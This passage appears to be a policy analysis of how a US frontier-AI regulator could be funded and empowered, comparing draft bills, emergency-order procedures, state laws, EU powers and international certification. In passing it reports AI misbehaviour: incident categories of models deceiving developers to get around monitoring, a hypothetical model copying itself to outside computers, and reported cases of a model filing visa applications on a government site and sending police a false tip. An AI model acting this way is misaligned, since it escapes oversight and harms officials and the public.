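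Banks could also change regulators. In 2007, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision and began paying its fees there. Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. AI developers would have less freedom to move if the law named a single federal regulator. But with only six companies paying, at least one would have to provide a sixth or more of the money, a larger share than Washington Mutual's. Congress could have the Treasury collect the levy, and could guarantee the regulator's budget even if a company failed or stopped developing frontier AI.

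Profit would be a poor basis for a levy on AI companies. The EU charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide profit, and companies without a profit have paid nothing. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss, according to its securities filing of 2 November. A levy on computing or development spending would cover companies like it and would rise with the amount of work to supervise.

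In September 2025 an EU court sided with Meta and TikTok, which had challenged their bills under the EU's levy, because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method. The Commission had up to a year to correct the error.

### Endowments and standing funds

An endowment would need money only once. If a regulator spent 4 percent of its endowment each year, a common rule for universities, an annual budget of $100 million would require:

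$100 million ÷ 0.04 = $2.5 billion

If the six accord companies split this equally, each would pay about $417 million. A company that had already paid couldn't threaten to stop, so the regulator could act against it without risking its funding. But a fall in the stock market would shrink the budget, and costs in AI have grown much faster than investments usually do. Outsiders would also have little influence over an endowed regulator that did its job badly. An endowment therefore suits an independent testing institute better than an agency with the power to stop a company's product.

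Relying on donations is worse, because donors expect something in return. In 2001 Enron considered giving $500,000 to the foundation behind international accounting standards. A partner at Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, wrote that the company wanted to know whether the gift would give it more access to the people who wrote the rules.

Congress can also create a standing fund that doesn't need a new vote each year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers and borrowers, draws its money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal limit. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress cut the limit by almost half. A majority in Congress can therefore still weaken a regulator that has a standing fund, even though the fund protects it from annual bargaining and shutdowns.

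### Two drafts and a companion bill

The American proposals of 2026 show how quickly a regulator's resources can disappear from a bill. In early June, U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have made CAISI the regulator. Later that month, the House Science Committee took up another bill by Obernolte on CAISI. The FRONTIER Act followed in July.

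| | June draft | House Science bill | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | CAISI, established by law in the Commerce Department | A renamed center inside NIST | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Authorized money | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | None |
| Fees | From licensed auditors and large developers, up to the center's costs | None | For registration only |
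| Experts outside the normal pay scale | No limit on the number | At most 15 | No provision |
| Role in regulation | Licenses auditors and reviews their reports | None | Writes the rules and licenses auditors |

The June draft would fund CAISI through both appropriations and fees. It authorizes $100 million a year, which Congress would still have to provide, although Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the draft itself would appropriate the money. CAISI could carry over unspent money. It could also charge IVOs and large developers enough to recover its costs and spend that income without another vote in Congress. Fees could make up for a shortfall in appropriations, but CAISI would need some public money to start because it would first have to set the fees through public rulemaking.

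The draft would also have removed NIST's limit of 15 special appointments and let CAISI hire any number of experts at up to the Vice President's official salary. The director would have had to tell Congress every year which skills were missing.

But the U.S. House of Representatives text also gave CAISI 27 duties. Besides licensing auditors, the center would have developed tools for detecting synthetic images, examined weaknesses in the supply of computer chips and kept a list of occupations that needed training. The same $100 million would have had to cover all of this work, including licensing and auditing. The section that created the center would have expired after three years. Engineers might reasonably have worried about leaving secure jobs to work there, and developers could have hoped to outlast the regulator.

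The Science Committee approved its bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The version prepared for that meeting, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), offers $20 million a year, a fifth of the June draft's funding, and keeps the limit of 15 special hires. Fifteen experts at $290,000 each would cost about $4.4 million a year, less than a quarter of that funding. The center could therefore have money left for more experts without being allowed to pay them enough.

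The bill also states that the center's director has no power to regulate or enforce anything. Developers would test their models with the center voluntarily, and governments couldn't use the information developers shared to regulate them. This might make companies more willing to cooperate, but a regulator in the same department might be unable to use the center's best evidence. The Secretary of Commerce could study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency, but wouldn't have to.

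The July bill made an Under Secretary of Commerce the regulator. The office's only legal basis is a definition in the U.S. House of Representatives text, which describes an Under Secretary "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Commerce Department's other under secretaries must be nominated by the President and approved by the Senate. Skipping the Senate would fill the post faster, but it would deny senators a public hearing on the person who decides which auditors are good enough. The Under Secretary would depend heavily on the Secretary of Commerce, because the post has no fixed term and the office has no budget of its own.

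The regulator would still have substantial duties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists three sets of rules due within 180 days, on safety frameworks, auditors' licenses and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports, keep a public register of developers and oversee the IVOs. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to hire someone. If the regulator waited that long for its first specialists, it would have about 80 days left to draft the rules, collect public comments and answer them. The comment period usually takes at least 30 days.

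Registration fees wouldn't help much, because they could cover only the cost of handling developers' disclosure statements. The Under Secretary would need another source of money to examine auditors' plans or investigate an incident. The Secretary could lend staff to the office from CAISI or elsewhere in the department, but that would take them away from their existing work.

The gap may partly result from how the House divides its work. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the July bill as part of the wider Great American AI Act framework, so its sponsors may have expected to deal with CAISI separately. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, while the Science Committee had already dealt with CAISI. If both bills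 passed as written, the regulator would still have no authorized budget, and the testing center couldn't regulate.

Neither bill was close to passing in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act of November could still supply the missing money and staff, but the main change that Hashim and colleagues reported doesn't give the Under Secretary either. That change leaves stronger state laws in force. It could even make the shortage more visible, because California might have better-funded evaluators than the federal government. A short amendment could restore the June draft's funding, cost-recovery fees and hiring powers.

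### Could the companies pay for it?

The June draft's $100 million would pay for a regulator of moderate size. Suppose it spent 60 percent of the money on staff, at an average salary of $250,000 plus 35 percent for benefits. Each employee would cost $337,500, so it could afford:

$60 million ÷ $337,500 ≈ 178 people

The other $40 million would pay for computing, secure offices and outside specialists. With 178 people, the regulator would be larger than the EU's AI Office was in 2025 but near the bottom of the range Stein and colleagues had in mind.

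Split equally among the six companies that signed the White House accord, the bill would be:

$100 million ÷ 6 ≈ $17 million each

For Anthropic, this annual payment would equal about 0.1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The equal split is only an illustration, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and a levy based on development spending would charge the largest developers more. Even a regulator three times as large would cost each company about $50 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter.

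The leading companies can therefore easily afford to fund a capable regulator. A small newcomer might not be able to, so Congress could exempt companies below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion in AI spending over three years from the fees. Congress would also have to fund the regulator's first year or two with public money, because the regulator needs staff before it can write the rule that sets its fees.

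## What the regulator can order, and who enforces it

Even a well-staffed, well-funded regulator can do little if the law gives it no power to act on what it finds. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advised regulators to start with persuasion and move up to fines and closures only when a company doesn't cooperate. They thought persuasion worked better when the company knew that harsher measures were available. Companies know that a regulator whose only power is to shut them down will rarely dare to use it.

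### From questions to prosecution

The table compares the powers in the July text of the FRONTIER Act with those in two laws that already exist:

| Power | FRONTIER Act, July text | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get information | Incident reports, risk summaries, audits, extra assessments by an IVO | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Documents on request, and access to test the model |
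| Order a correction | Through a court, or as a condition for lifting an emergency order | No | Yes |
| Fine | Up to $1 million a day for most violations, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Stop a model | In an emergency | No | Yes |
| Prosecute | Up to 10 years in prison for willfully defying an emergency order | No | No |

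Regulators can also publish what they find, which costs little and can hurt a company's reputation. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish redacted audit reports. But the government's annual report on safety incidents would leave out company names, so customers couldn't use it to avoid a careless developer.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm: the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The essay complains that officials would learn a lot but could act only on large events. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers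 no way to report a violation. Members of the public could report incidents, but an employee who knew that managers were ignoring the safety framework might have no incident to report.

### The emergency order

Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. To do so, the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An order could be narrow, such as cutting off one group of users or letting a model keep running only with certain safeguards on.

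The finding must be in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, staff must first apply them in a technical assessment. But the U.S. House of Representatives text doesn't require anyone to publish methods, so no assessment is needed if the Secretary never publishes any. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't have to follow the advice.

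The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.
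4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer waits until 11 March to ask for a hearing, the decision is due by 10 April. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in effect, and it lapses on 15 April, five days after the decision is due. A final order issued on 15 April would run until 14 July, so the model could be unavailable for four and a half months before the Secretary had to justify the order again.

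At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low bar. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, whereas an airline that appeals an emergency FAA order goes to a separate board.

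Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on the ground that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. If the Secretary stops a developer by mistake, the developer could therefore lose 45 days before a judge looks at the facts. This limit makes the order fast, but it may conflict with the free-speech cases that require prompt court review, if judges apply those cases to AI models. Once the developer can sue, the order stays in force unless the court pauses it. The judge can set the order aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary, but not simply because the judge would have weighed the risk differently.

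Violating an order for its full 45 days could cost a company:

45 × $10 million = $450 million

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so the daily fine would be about 5 percent of that. A leading developer might find it cheaper to pay than to switch off its best model. The threat of prison for executives who willfully defy an order is probably a stronger deterrent. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without the usual proof that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

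The bill would also bar any federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the June action against Anthropic had been based on such a risk, the bill would have entitled the company to the evidence and a hearing. But the Commerce Department used its export powers and cited only national security. A future administration could do the same, and the developer would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was the real reason.

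### Models in internal use

An emergency order would be easiest to carry out when the model runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch it off. Learning of the danger in time would be harder, because large developers would normally report the risks of internal use every three months, and a model could be in use for weeks before officials read about it. An IVO might alert officials sooner, but only the largest developers would have one.

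Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, appeared to refer to the break-in at Hugging Face when she and her colleagues introduced the bill. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said in a release from Rep. Trahan's office. But the Secretary could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the break-in, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed it.

Someone would also have to check that a suspended model was off, and the section on emergency orders provides no inspectors for this. Evaluators already working inside the company could compare its computing records with what managers told the government, which is a good argument for having them there before an emergency. If the model had copied itself to outside computers, the government would also need help from their owners to shut down the copies.

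### Models with published weights

An order could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but it could do much less once they were published. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them alone would not be acting in concert with anyone. A website that kept offering the weights after learning of the order might be, though it would probably dispute that.

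The order would cover altered versions of the original model as well as models distilled from it, so a developer couldn't make a small change and release the model under a new name. It wouldn't reach people unconnected to the developer who made such changes independently. A cheap open model like GLM-5.2 would probably be below the compute threshold even if an American company had made it.

### The White House's reporting demand of October 2026

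Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, but in October the administration announced that one reporting duty was already compulsory. Anthropic had told the government about incidents it discovered in late September. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during tests, and a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

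On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full. They said AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent the incidents from happening again. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

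The task force cited no statute as the basis for this duty, set no deadline in days, didn't define an incident and named no penalty. It mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, presumably the September accord, but that agreement is voluntary. President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require reports on large training runs. Trump's June 2026 order doesn't provide a legal basis either, because its framework for frontier models relies on voluntary cooperation, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains.

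The demand is therefore closer to pressure than to law. Officials can cause problems for a company that ignores it, as they did for Anthropic in June. Prosecutors could also use existing laws against computer crime and false statements to the government, but these generally require proof that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. That is hard to prove when a model filled in the form without anyone telling it to.

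Stan reports that the planned warning system should cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A statute could make such reports enforceable, but it would need to define clearly which incidents count. Under the FRONTIER Act, the visa applications would count only if they amounted to a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. If they did, Anthropic would have missed the 72-hour deadline, because it contacted the State Department on 8 October, at least a week after discovering the incidents.

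### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Office has broader legal powers than any American body that deals with frontier models. It can demand documents from a developer and test a model itself, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall couldn't reach weights people have already downloaded. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing to provide information or access. The developer can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

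These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't appear to have used these powers to fine a developer or withdraw a model yet, which isn't surprising after four months. It has used older powers against AI products. In January 2026, for instance, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, into X's use of the Grok chatbot.

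### What the states can do

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. Large developers can face these penalties for breaking their own published safety frameworks.

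The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread the framework. The attorney general's office would not comment on whether it was investigating, and California doesn't appear to have fined any developer under SB 53 so far. The dispute shows that a company's own promises can be hard to enforce, because the company can write them vaguely. Singer and colleagues conclude that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

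New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state can't enforce it yet. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers, will receive developers' filings and write rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 had penalties ten times as high and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law.

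Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, follows the same pattern and also relies on the state attorney general, but its required audits should give the attorney general better evidence than the company's own account. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The think tank usually favors light regulation, so its support suggests that the basic approach of the three laws appeals to more than the Democrats who wrote them. But none of the three laws gives officials a power like the federal emergency order to stop a model.

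### The dispute over preemption

The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act was meant to override the California, New York and Illinois laws on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could not impose new duties on AI developers in those areas, but they could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

The June draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state rules for the development of AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. The July text is narrower and would probably not block that law, but its ban has no end date.

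The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country and can't train a different one for each state. After an accident, its security staff might have to send reports to several governments with different deadlines and definitions while trying to contain the damage. The strictest large state would also effectively set the rules for everyone, although people elsewhere can't vote for its legislators. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

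The best argument against preempting state laws is that Congress could replace working laws with weaker ones, or leave a period with none. The July text's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but large developers would get a year to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and the federal ones would begin on 1 January 2028. A state law is also a useful backup if the federal regulator runs short of money or a later administration decides not to enforce the federal law.

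As a partial safeguard, the July text would let state attorneys general request the federal reports and sue developers for the federal fines. But if the US Attorney General filed a separate case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

Under the November revision, federal law would set only a minimum, and states could keep stronger rules. This seems better while the federal system is untested, partly because the existing state laws resemble one another and the largest developers can afford to comply with all of them. Congress could remove much of the duplication by requiring states to accept a copy of the federal incident report. The revision may lose the bill some votes, though, because relief from state rules was one of the bill's main benefits for industry.

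Unless Congress preempts state AI laws, their opponents have to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel these laws, so in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over them. Those lawsuits may be difficult to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. A state can therefore set conditions for selling a product made elsewhere, at least if it treats local companies the same way.

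### Developers abroad

Countries can also regulate foreign developers that do business in their markets. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps its documents and deals with the AI Office. Developers of open models are exempt from this requirement unless their models pose systemic risks. The FRONTIER Act would also cover foreign companies that do business with Americans, but a company without American staff or assets could ignore a fine.

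Governments can then turn to domestic companies that distribute the product. In 2024 Congress barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but it achieved little for a year because President Trump postponed enforcement while he negotiated a deal.

These measures work better on apps than on weights. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, the app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights and run the model themselves. The authority was worried about personal data going to China. Running the model locally largely solves that problem, but it would not stop a more dangerous model from helping someone make a weapon.

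In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a new international organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole countries instead of individual companies. To qualify, a country would have to show that it had good rules for its developers and enforced them. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and would not export advanced chips or other essential supplies to them. Each government would inspect its own companies, so the organization would need to see fewer secrets.

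Aviation already works somewhat like this. The FAA checks whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023, after changing its aviation law. In finance, similarly, an international body publishes a "gray list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

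But most of the countries on the gray list have had small or medium-sized economies. China matters most for AI, and it has its own frontier developers and is building its own chip industry. Refusing all Chinese goods made with AI would soon mean refusing most Chinese goods, and customs officers couldn't tell from inspecting a product whether a certified model had helped design it. The threat of trade restrictions would be more credible against a small country that tried to attract developers with lax rules. The United States might also fail the inspection, since it has no binding federal law on frontier models.
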